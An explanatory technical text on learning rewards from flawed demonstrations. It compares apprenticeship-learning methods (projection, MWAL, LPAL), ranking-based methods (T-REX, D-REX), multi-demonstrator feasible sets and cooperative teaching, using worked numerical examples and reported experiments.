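Demonstrations include the demonstrator's mistakes, and two of the four methods can't reliably correct those mistakes in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded.

The Ng-Russell program, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from the set of rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. A planner that maximises a reward from this set gets either the demonstrator's policy or another that scores equally well under that reward. This other policy may collect more or less true reward than the demonstrator, and the program cannot select for the better outcome.

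The soft-penalty version of the program is a partial exception. In the hundred-room example, it can return a reward that sends a planner straight to room 100, without the demonstrator's detour through room 2. This helps only if the detour was a mistake. If the demonstrator had a reason to visit room 2 first, the planner would skip something they wanted.

The projection algorithm matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, so its final policy has about the same value as the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire write that the learner does "almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly". If a demonstrator collects 4 of one good feature and 5 of another, the algorithm looks for a policy that collects (4, 5), even if a policy with (6, 6) is available. To improve on the demonstrator, a designer has to pick a better policy by hand, as Abbeel and Ng allow.

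### The condition for a guaranteed improvement

MWAL and LPAL look for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over the demonstrator, v*. They allow any reward weights that are non-negative and sum to one. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order in which the two players choose doesn't matter:

v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μE]

= min over w of max over π of [w·μ(π) − w·μE]

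For fixed weights w, the inner maximum in the second line is the value of the best policy minus the value of the demonstrator's policy. This shortfall is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal under w. The outer minimum is the smallest shortfall over all allowed weights. Some allowed weights always attain it, because the shortfall changes continuously with w and the allowed weights form a closed and bounded set.

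So v* is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal, from the usual starting states, under at least one allowed weighting. Otherwise v* is positive, which by the first line means that some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature at once. A guaranteed improvement is therefore possible only when the demonstrator is suboptimal under every allowed reward.

The three policies in the section on MWAL have feature expectations of (9, 2) for a, (2, 9) for b and (6, 6) for c. The learner can also copy the demonstrator. With the demonstrator at (4, 5), v* was 10/7, which is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the weights most favourable to the demonstrator.

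Now suppose the demonstrator follows policy a, at (9, 2). This policy is optimal whenever the first feature's weight is at least 4/7, so v* is zero. If the true weights are equal, the demonstrator gets 5.5 and could get 6 by switching to c. But LPAL has to return a, because no other policy collects 9 of the first feature. If only the second feature matters, the learned policy gets 2 out of a possible 9. The recordings would look the same whether the demonstrator cares mostly about the first feature or chooses badly.

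The same problem arises with a driver who uses the fast lane out of habit. Someone who cared only about speed would also use the fast lane, so MWAL and LPAL can't treat the habit as a mistake.

Tailgating in the slow lane is different, because the driver gets closer to other cars without going any faster. Suppose the tailgater's totals are 6 for speed and 3 for closeness, while a driver who keeps a normal distance has 6 and 1. No allowed weighting makes tailgating optimal, because a driver with any concern for closeness would do better at a normal distance, and one who cared only about speed would use the fast lane. The learner gets the best guaranteed lead, 6/7, by keeping a normal distance and using the fast lane on two trips in seven.

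Under this driver's true weights, 0.4 on speed and −0.6 on closeness, that mix is worth 1.46, compared with 0.6 for tailgating. Staying in the slow lane at a normal distance would be worth 1.8, so the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement isn't necessarily the one that improves most under the true reward.

The guaranteed improvement also depends on the number of features. Syed notes that with a single feature, the problem reduces to finding the best policy for a known reward. In that case, v* is the demonstrator's whole shortfall. Each added feature lowers v* or leaves it unchanged, because the learner must beat the demonstrator on that feature too. A designer who adds features to describe the reward more accurately may therefore lose the guaranteed improvement.

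The units of the features affect the size of v* but not whether it is positive. If the designer halves every value of the second feature in the three-policy example, v* falls from 1.43 to 0.91, but policy c still beats the demonstrator on both features.

### Features that rule out improvement

If an allowed weighting of the features gives every state the same reward, v* is zero whatever the demonstrator does, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

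Entering both a feature and its negative has this effect, because equal weights on the two cancel out. If the learner exceeds the demonstrator on the feature, it falls short by the same amount on the negative, so it can avoid a deficit only by matching the demonstrator exactly on that feature. Syed proves that any policy that achieves v* must match the demonstrator in this way. If the designer enters every feature with both signs, MWAL and LPAL have to match all the demonstrator's totals, as the projection algorithm does.

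One uncertain sign removes the guarantee, though improvement may still be possible. Suppose the demonstrator is at (4, 5) and the designer is unsure only about the first feature's sign. The learned policy must then collect exactly 4 of that feature, but it can collect from 5 to 7.5 of the second, reaching the maximum with an equal mix of b and c. All these policies have the same smallest lead, zero, so v* is no basis for preferring 7.5 to 5.

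A constant feature has the same effect, since no policy can score higher than the demonstrator on it. When Syed and Schapire translate the projection algorithm's assumptions into their own, they add the negative of every feature and also a feature that is always zero. They add the zero feature because the absolute values of the projection algorithm's weights may sum to less than one, and it would make v* zero even without the negated features.

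v* is also zero when the features divide the states into groups, like the regions in the 2008 gridworlds, because equal weights on all of them give a constant reward. The fix for the driver who likes medium speed best has the same effect, since it uses one yes-or-no feature for each of the three speeds. These features can express the driver's preference, but the learner can no longer assume that faster is better.

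A designer who knows that some regions are worthless can leave them out of the features. Suppose a demonstrator spends 3 of 10 discounted steps in each of two useful regions and 4 in a worthless one. With a feature for each region, v* is zero. If the designer drops the worthless region's feature, and the layout allows a policy that spends 5 steps in each useful region, the learner can beat the demonstrator by 2 steps in both.

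LPAL's solution also includes a number B, which estimates v*. If each of the demonstrator's estimated totals is within ε of the truth, B is within ε of v*, so if B is larger than ε, the demonstrator falls short under every allowed weighting. B can be far from v* when recordings stop early. With γ = 0.99, 50-step recordings and 64 region features, B could be as high as 0.95 even when v* is zero.

### The cost of a wrong sign

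MWAL and LPAL can improve on a demonstrator because the designer specifies whether more or less of each feature is better. If the designer gets this wrong for a feature, the same calculation can produce a policy worse than the demonstrator's.

When the demonstrator's feature expectations are (4, 5), the learned policy follows c six times in seven and b otherwise. Its feature expectations are (5.43, 6.43), each 1.43 higher than the demonstrator's. Suppose the first feature is harmful and the second is irrelevant, so the true weights are (−1, 0). The learned policy then scores −5.43, which is worse than the demonstrator's −4.

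The loss of 1.43 is the same size as the predicted gain because the policy learned by MWAL or LPAL collects at least v* more of every feature than the demonstrator does. If the true reward is the negative of one feature, the policy must do worse than the demonstrator by at least v*, so a larger predicted gain means a larger minimum loss.

A wrong sign on a minor feature does less damage. In this example, the learned policy exceeds the demonstrator by 1.43 on each feature, so its advantage in true reward is 1.43 times the sum of the true weights. With true weights of (−0.2, 0.8), it still beats the demonstrator by 0.86, but with (−0.5, 0.5) it only matches it.

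Entering the first feature with both signs would have prevented the loss. The learned policy would then collect exactly 4 of it and score −4, like the demonstrator. A designer therefore has to decide whether they are sure enough of a feature's sign to give up this protection by using only that sign. Using both signs would have worked better on Boularias and Chaib-Draa's racetracks, where LPAL maximised features such as hitting obstacles.

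### Two driving experiments

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL and the projection algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway with random traffic. They used the three features described earlier, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A "fast" demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. A "bad" demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran MWAL without a demonstrator.

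| Demonstrator | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad demonstrator is the clear case of a positive v*. Driving at medium speed without accidents is better on all three features, so it scores higher than the demonstrator's driving under every allowed reward. MWAL learned to drive the same way it did when given no demonstrations.

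For the fast demonstrator, v* is zero because no policy can drive faster than top speed. MWAL still cut collisions by more than half. The learned policy didn't slow down to avoid the rest because, as Syed explains, the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case any slower policy would do worse than the demonstrator.

Watching the fast demonstrator therefore made MWAL's driving more dangerous. It had one collision every two seconds, compared with none when it had no demonstrations. If collisions matter much more than speed, the designer would have done better to discard the recordings. This is a drawback of guaranteeing that the learned policy is no worse than the demonstrator's under any allowed weights.

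Syed and colleagues used a similar simulator in 2008 to compare MWAL with LPAL. Each of their three demonstrators was as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The "fast" demonstrator drove at top speed but often hit cars and left the road. The "avoid" demonstrator drove slowly and never hit anyone, but often left the road. The "road" demonstrator drove slowly and stayed on the road, but hit cars.

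When the true reward depended only on the demonstrator's best feature, both methods matched the demonstrator's score exactly. No improvement was possible there. Syed and colleagues then averaged each policy's value over 10,000 randomly chosen sets of true weights:

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's score | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoid | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

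Both methods beat every demonstrator, and MWAL's gain was between 2.6 and 3.6 times as large as LPAL's.

The theory assumes that the weights sum to one, but the random weights can't have done so. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible totals are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other features. Weights drawn uniformly from those that sum to one would average a third each, so no policy could have an average score above 6.67. The scores make sense if each weight was drawn separately between 0 and 1, which raises the limit to 10. The different scale doesn't change the ranking of the policies, since it multiplies every average score by the same factor.

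The guarantee doesn't explain these gains. Every demonstrator had the highest possible total on one feature, so v* was zero in all three cases. MWAL and LPAL therefore have the same guarantee here, only to do no worse than the demonstrator.

### Why MWAL gained more than LPAL

Syed and colleagues describe the difference as a matter of breaking ties. When several policies are better than the demonstrator's, LPAL doesn't necessarily return the best of them.

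We can see why from the linear program. With the fast demonstrator, B can't rise above zero, because no policy can beat the demonstrator on speed. Every policy that is at least as good as the demonstrator on all three features is then a solution, including the demonstrator's own. Avoiding more collisions doesn't raise B, so LPAL's gain depends on which solution the solver returns. Syed and colleagues used the cvx package, which typically relies on interior-point solvers. These tend to return a point in the middle of a set of tied solutions, which may be why LPAL gained something but not as much as it could have.

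MWAL multiplies each weight by a positive number in every round, so no weight reaches zero, and even a feature on which the policy is far ahead of the demonstrator keeps some influence. If two policies are equally fast, an exact planner always ranks the one with fewer collisions higher. An approximate planner might not, since the weight on collisions can eventually become smaller than the planner's error.

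The 2007 run without a demonstrator also had a tie. The features for collisions and leaving the road never exceed 1/2, and the speed feature is 1/2 even for a slow car. Driving slowly therefore has the same worst case as driving at medium speed, as long as neither causes accidents. MWAL chose medium speed, which is better whenever speed has any weight.

The result for the "avoid" demonstrator also fits. A policy that drives at medium speed, hits nobody and stays on the road has totals of 7.5, 5 and 5. If each random weight averages one half, its score is 8.75, and MWAL scored 8.76. In the 2007 simulator, medium was the fastest speed at which the car could avoid every collision. If the same was true in 2008, MWAL found about the best policy that, like the demonstrator, avoids every collision.

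Syed later formalized this kind of tie-breaking. A lexicographically optimal policy has the largest possible smallest lead, with ties broken by the second-smallest lead, and so on through all the features. He proves that MWAL reaches such a policy if the leads in the best solution are all different, β is close enough to 1, and the algorithm runs for long enough. He speculates that this may be why MWAL did better than LPAL.

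MWAL doesn't always break ties well, as Syed himself proves. Multiplying the numbers in one version of his counterexample by 20 gives four policies with these leads over the demonstrator:

| Policy | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

An equal mix of policies 1 and 2 leads by (8, 8, 16), while an equal mix of policies 3 and 4 leads by only (8, 8, 8). Both have a smallest lead of 8, the most that any mix can guarantee, but the first is clearly better. MWAL eventually chooses only policies 3 and 4, whatever the value of β, because the third feature soon has so little weight that the planner's choice depends mainly on small differences between the first two weights. The planner then picks the policy with the largest lead on whichever of those two features has more weight.

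Each choice is the best response to that round's weights, but their average achieves only half of what was possible on the third feature. The best solution here has equal leads on the first two features, so Syed's condition for good tie-breaking doesn't hold.

A lexicographically optimal policy is also less sensitive to the features' units. If the designer multiplies the first two features by 1.5, the mix of policies 1 and 2 leads by (12, 12, 16) and still maximizes the smallest lead. The mix of policies 3 and 4 no longer does, because it leads by (12, 12, 8) and its smallest lead is 8 rather than 12.

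A second linear program could probably fix LPAL's weakness. After finding the best B, the user would maximise the sum of the leads while keeping every lead at or above B. In the four-policy example, this would select the mix of policies 1 and 2, or another mix with the same leads. Syed describes a method by Miltersen and Sørensen that finds a lexicographically optimal strategy by solving a sequence of linear programs. Their method works on the full payoff table, which is far too large here, but the same idea should work with LPAL's visit counts.

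Syed and colleagues recommend MWAL when the designer suspects the demonstrator is far from optimal, and LPAL when the problem has many states or features. The driving results support this advice, but they come from one toy simulator with three features and three artificial demonstrators. The 2008 experiment also gives only average scores, which don't show how LPAL's policies drove.

Later methods try more directly to improve on each feature. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) and *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) build on subdominance, which measures how far a run is from beating a demonstrated run on every feature by a chosen margin. Ziebart and colleagues used this measure for imitation in 2022. The 2025 method determines separately for each feature which demonstrations still influence the policy, so a feature that can't be improved needn't stop progress on the others.

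If the subdominance is zero, the learned run beats the demonstration on every feature, so it is acceptable under any reward that made the demonstration acceptable. The 2025 method aims for a margin rather than a bare win so that the improvement carries over to new cases. Earlier work looked for reward weights whose optimal run has low subdominance. Because finding optimal runs is impractical in many realistic problems, the 2025 method adjusts a flexible policy directly. *Superhuman Fairness* points out that subdominance, like Syed and Schapire's method, assumes the designer knows the sign of every feature.

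## What rankings and several demonstrators add

MWAL and LPAL can improve on a flawed demonstrator because the designer knows the sign of every feature. Without that knowledge, the learner needs another way to tell which parts of the behaviour were mistakes. A ranking of several runs can provide this information. A group of demonstrators with different faults, or a single demonstrator who is trying to teach, can also provide it to some extent.

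### Rewards fitted to a ranking

Take the tailgating driver, whose trips in the slow lane collect 6 for speed and 3 for closeness. Suppose there are two more recordings, one of the car staying parked, with totals (0, 0), and one of it tailgating in the fast lane, with (9, 6). The driver considers the slow-lane trip better than either of these. Each comparison puts a linear inequality on the weights:

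6w₁ + 3w₂ > 0

−3w₁ − 3w₂ > 0

Together they imply that speed is good, closeness is bad, and the weight on closeness is between one and two times the size of the weight on speed. The true ratio is 1.5. For any weights in this range, the best policy is to drive in the slow lane at a normal distance, with totals of (6, 1). Nobody demonstrated this policy, but it is worth 1.8 to the driver, three times as much as the best recorded trip. The policy with the best guaranteed lead, chosen using only the signs of the weights, was worth 1.46.

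Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and Rᵢ is the sum of these rewards along run i. The model's probability that run j is better than run i is

exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities agree with the ranking. A reward of zero everywhere makes every probability one half, so it can't fit a ranking without ties. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy that earns the most learned reward. T-REX doesn't need a list of features or a record of actions, and it solves one planning problem instead of one per round.

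The researchers tested T-REX on Atari video games and on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. To get robot runs of varying quality, they trained an agent on the true reward, saved it every five training steps and recorded one run from each saved version. T-REX received only the worst of these runs, as few as nine, ranked by their true reward. Across the benchmarks, the learned policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method also worked when the ranking contained substantial errors, and when runs were ranked simply by the order in which an improving learner had produced them.

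The robot tasks suit this kind of extrapolation because more speed is always better in them. It can fail for the driver who likes medium speed best. If all the recorded trips were slow, this driver would rank the faster ones higher. A network that learned "faster is better" from that ranking would send the car to top speed, because the ranking doesn't show where more speed stops helping.

A second paper, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, gives a condition that guarantees an improvement. Let εR be the largest difference in any state between the learned reward and the true one, and let εΦ be the largest difference in any feature total between the learned policy and the optimal one. If the absolute values of the learned weights add up to at most 1, the learned policy beats the demonstrations whenever

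V(optimal policy) − V(demonstrations) > εΦ + 2εR/(1 − γ)

The tailgater falls short by 1.2. At γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.05 per step uses up 1.0 of this, so the feature totals must agree to within 0.2. An error of 0.06 uses up the full 1.2. The condition requires the demonstrator to be suboptimal only under the true reward, whereas a positive v* requires it to be suboptimal under every allowed weighting. But checking the condition requires knowing the true reward. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since adding 1 to every learned reward makes εR much larger without changing behaviour.

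The same paper shows that about seven comparisons rule out 99% of the volume of possible weights if they cut the space at random. Real comparisons between similar runs may cut in nearly the same direction. With many features, the remaining 1% can also be wide. In ten dimensions, for example, a ball with 1% of the original volume still has 63% of the original radius.

### Rankings without a person to rank

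Ranking runs is tedious, and many old recordings come without rankings. The second paper's method, D-REX, generates rankings automatically. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, then adds more and more random actions and assumes that each increase makes the result worse. T-REX learns a reward from these artificial rankings. Features that become more common as the noise grows are probably bad, and features that become rarer are probably good. D-REX can therefore infer the signs of the features from the noise, whereas Syed and Schapire's method required the designer to know them. On simulated robots and Atari games, Brown and colleagues report that D-REX could substantially outperform the demonstrator.

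D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour. Syed and Schapire's "bad" driver, who tries to hit cars and leave the road, would probably do worse than random, and D-REX would then learn reward weights with the wrong signs. A persistent habit can also lead to the wrong reward. The driver who uses the fast lane out of habit is better off in the slow lane, and random lane changes would sometimes put the car there. D-REX would count those trips as worse and learn that the fast lane is good.

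Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis object in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* that the link between noise and performance is supported only by experiments, and that policies trained to copy a demonstrator drift into states the demonstrator never visited. They instead write requirements such as "reach the goal within 20 seconds and never touch an obstacle" in a formal language, and rank runs by scores for how well they meet each requirement. This works only for tasks whose requirements someone can write down.

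### Several flawed demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for neither a ranking nor any near-perfect behaviour. They require a declared bound for each demonstrator: demonstrator k is at most εₖ worse than optimal under the true reward. To fix the scale, they make the rewards non-negative and let them sum to one over all state-action pairs. They also multiply visit counts by 1 − γ, so that those sum to one as well. With xₖ for demonstrator k's rescaled visit counts, a reward r stays in the feasible set if some values u(s) satisfy

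(1 − γ) Σ p₀(s)u(s) − Σ r(s,a)xₖ(s,a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

u(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)u(s′) for every state s and action a

With one demonstrator and ε = 0, this describes the same kind of feasible set as Ng and Russell's inequalities. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when, under some reward still in the set, the new demonstrator would be further from optimal than their declared bound allows.

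Both of the paper's guarantees concern the gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy can fall short of the best policy for a reward left in the set, when both policies are judged by that reward.

Under one guarantee, the gap is at most the total difference between a weighted average of the demonstrators' visit counts and the optimal policy's visit counts, plus the average of their declared bounds with the same weights. The guarantee holds for any weights, but the limit is low only if some mix of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. A mix's shortfall is the weighted average of its members' shortfalls, so at least one member must be nearly optimal too.

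The other guarantee depends on coverage, and here every demonstrator may be poor. Write L(r, x) for the shortfall of visit counts x under reward r, and x* for the optimal policy's visit counts. For any reward r′ under which x* is optimal,

L(r, xₖ) = L(r, x*) + (r − r′)·(x* − xₖ) + L(r′, xₖ)

Suppose r is a bad candidate, meaning that L(r, x*) is above δ. If the middle term is positive and L(r′, xₖ) is within δ of the declared bound εₖ, the total exceeds εₖ and demonstrator k's constraint removes r. If every bad candidate is removed this way by at least one demonstrator's constraint, the gap is at most δ. The declared bounds must be nearly exact, because a loose bound leaves room for bad candidates to satisfy the constraint.

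Unused actions limit both guarantees. A reward could be the same everywhere except for a small bonus on an action that neither the optimal policy nor any demonstrator ever takes, so they all miss the same bonus. If the bonus is worth as much as the smallest declared bound, the reward passes every check and the optimal policy falls short by that amount. With bounds of 0.1, the gap therefore can't get below 0.1 here unless the action is too rare for the bonus to be worth that much. Kim and colleagues suggest an optional constraint that makes actions nobody takes strictly worse. This would remove such rewards, but it would also penalise a good action that every demonstrator had overlooked.

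### Where majority opinion misleads

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular alternative, assumes that demonstrators choose noisily and picks the reward that makes all the recorded actions most probable. A simplified version of a counterexample in the 2026 paper shows how this can fail. Two actions have true rewards (1, 0). One person picks the better action 90% of the time, and ten others always pick the worse one. The declared bounds are 0.1 for the first person and 1 for the others. If the method treats everyone as equally noisy, it returns (0, 1), which reverses the true rewards. If it assumes in advance that the ten are noisier, it can still fail, but more such people are needed to outweigh the first person.

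The feasible set does better, because the careful person's bound holds however many others disagree. Within the set, the second action's reward can exceed the first's by at most 1/9. But even a gap this small can lead to bad behaviour. The set includes the reward (4/9, 5/9), and a planner that maximised it would always take the second action and earn no true reward.

Whether the method returns that reward depends on how it chooses from the set. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that gives the average demonstrator the largest lead over a baseline policy known to be much worse. If the baseline always takes the second action, their rule returns (1, 0). When no better baseline is available, they suggest a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In this example the average demonstrator is worse than that random policy, and using it as the baseline makes the rule return (4/9, 5/9).

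Their counterexample to ranking methods has three actions, of which only the first is rewarded. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two take the second 99% of the time and the first otherwise, and one always takes the third. The ranking places the first three demonstrators above the last but doesn't compare those three with each other. Two comparisons favour the second action and only one favours the first, so the fitted reward is (0, 1, 0). The failure depends on the missing comparisons, because the same fit would return (1, 0, 0) if the data also ranked the perfect demonstrator above the two who usually take the second action. T-REX normally receives a full ranking, so the example shows a problem with incomplete rankings more than a general defect in the method.

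### Tests on a grid and a language model

The grid experiment used 20×20 squares, a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent elsewhere. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal plans as if it weren't there. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal, different for each. Every demonstrator supplied 100 recordings of 40 steps, with a declared bound of 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps:

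| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator was close to optimal. Pooling the demonstrators' recordings barely helped maximum entropy, but it helped the feasible-set method a great deal. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking method, saying it did worse than both, and gave no figures for it.

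Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure. The selection rule is meant to avoid such rewards, but the results would be more convincing if they included the true value of a policy trained on each learned reward.

In the language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". The five demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. The test was harder than the training data in one respect, because the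 wrong solutions named a real tool, a kind of mistake no demonstrator made. But a reward that scores the wrong solution higher a quarter of the time would be an unreliable basis for further training, which the experiment didn't include.

The method's main practical difficulty is choosing the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out tasks. This works if the user can already measure performance, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

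### Teachers who want nearly the same thing

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies teachers who each act optimally for slightly different rewards, unlike the demonstrators discussed so far, who shared one reward and pursued it badly. Teacher i has weights w + ηᵢ, where w is shared and ηᵢ is random noise. The learner receives one recording from each teacher and must find a policy that does well under w.

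They propose averaging the feature totals over all the recordings and matching the result, for instance with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The learned policy is then worth about as much as picking a teacher at random and copying them. To see why this is reasonable, let μᵢ be teacher i's feature expectations and μ* those of the best policy under w. The teacher prefers their own policy, so (w + ηᵢ)·(μᵢ − μ*) is at least zero. Rearranging gives

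w·(μ* − μᵢ) ≤ ηᵢ·(μᵢ − μ*)

A teacher whose weights are only slightly off can therefore lose only a little under the shared reward.

Under the driver's weights of 0.4 and −0.6, which the teachers roughly share, the best choice is worth 1.8. A teacher with weights of 0.6 and −0.4 would choose the fast lane, which is worth only 0.6 under the shared weights. If one teacher in four does this, the averaged totals are (6.75, 2), worth 1.5. Averaging keeps the learner from copying an outlier and smooths out chance differences between recordings. It doesn't remove the effect of the teachers' differing weights, so the loss of 0.3 doesn't shrink as more teachers join. The bound on this loss grows with the noise and the number of features.

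With k features between −1 and 1 and weights of length at most 1, the learned policy comes within ε of a random teacher, with probability at least 1 − δ, if there are at least

72k ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

teachers. For three features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 1, where values can reach 17 in either direction, this is about 80,000 people, each recorded for 38 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that an earlier project on ethical dilemmas gathered data from 1.3 million.

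In the lane example, following the majority would have earned the full 1.8. But they prove that for some environments no algorithm can be sure of beating a random teacher, even with unlimited data. In their example, a compromise action is fairly good on two features, and two specialist actions are each better on one feature and slightly bad on the other. With equal shared weights, the compromise is best. But a teacher who leans far enough toward either feature prefers its specialist, and they can set the numbers so that exactly a third of the teachers prefer each action. By adding two more features, they find a second set of shared weights that gives the same three-way split but makes a different action best, so an observer can't tell which set is the true one.

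When teachers' choices determine the best action, a learner can sometimes find it even if few teachers choose it. For problems with a single state and Gaussian noise, Noothigattu and colleagues fit the shared weights so that the predicted share of teachers choosing each action matches the observed share. They tested this on 500 simulated teachers and three actions, again with one compromise and two specialists. As the specialists became more attractive, the most popular action was almost never the best one. The fitted weights still identified the compromise as best in essentially every run, until the share of teachers choosing it became tiny.

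Knowing the signs of the features wouldn't rescue MWAL here, because one teacher may like a feature that another dislikes.

### Demonstrations chosen to teach

An optimal demonstrator can also be a poor teacher. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

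Suppose θ = 0.49. If the person ignores the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that they prefer staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but a robot that infers they value the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

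The experiment used a grid where rewards were weighted sums of 3 or 10 features. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random square and acted on what it had learned. Expert demonstrations maximized reward. Instructive demonstrations gave up some reward so that their feature totals would be closer to those the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. On one map with two valuable areas, the instructive demonstration visited both, while the expert demonstration went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

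Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations and estimated the reward weights more accurately. It did so even though it used ordinary maximum-entropy learning, which doesn't account for teaching. The robot did best when it assumed a moderately noisy demonstrator. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstrations, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same path.

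Unlike people, the simulated teacher knew its own weights as numbers and knew how the robot would interpret each path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still expect experienced users to start teaching this way, which would make their demonstrations less optimal but more useful. The Ng-Russell program could infer the wrong reward from such a user, because it would treat a detour made to teach the robot as something the user wanted.
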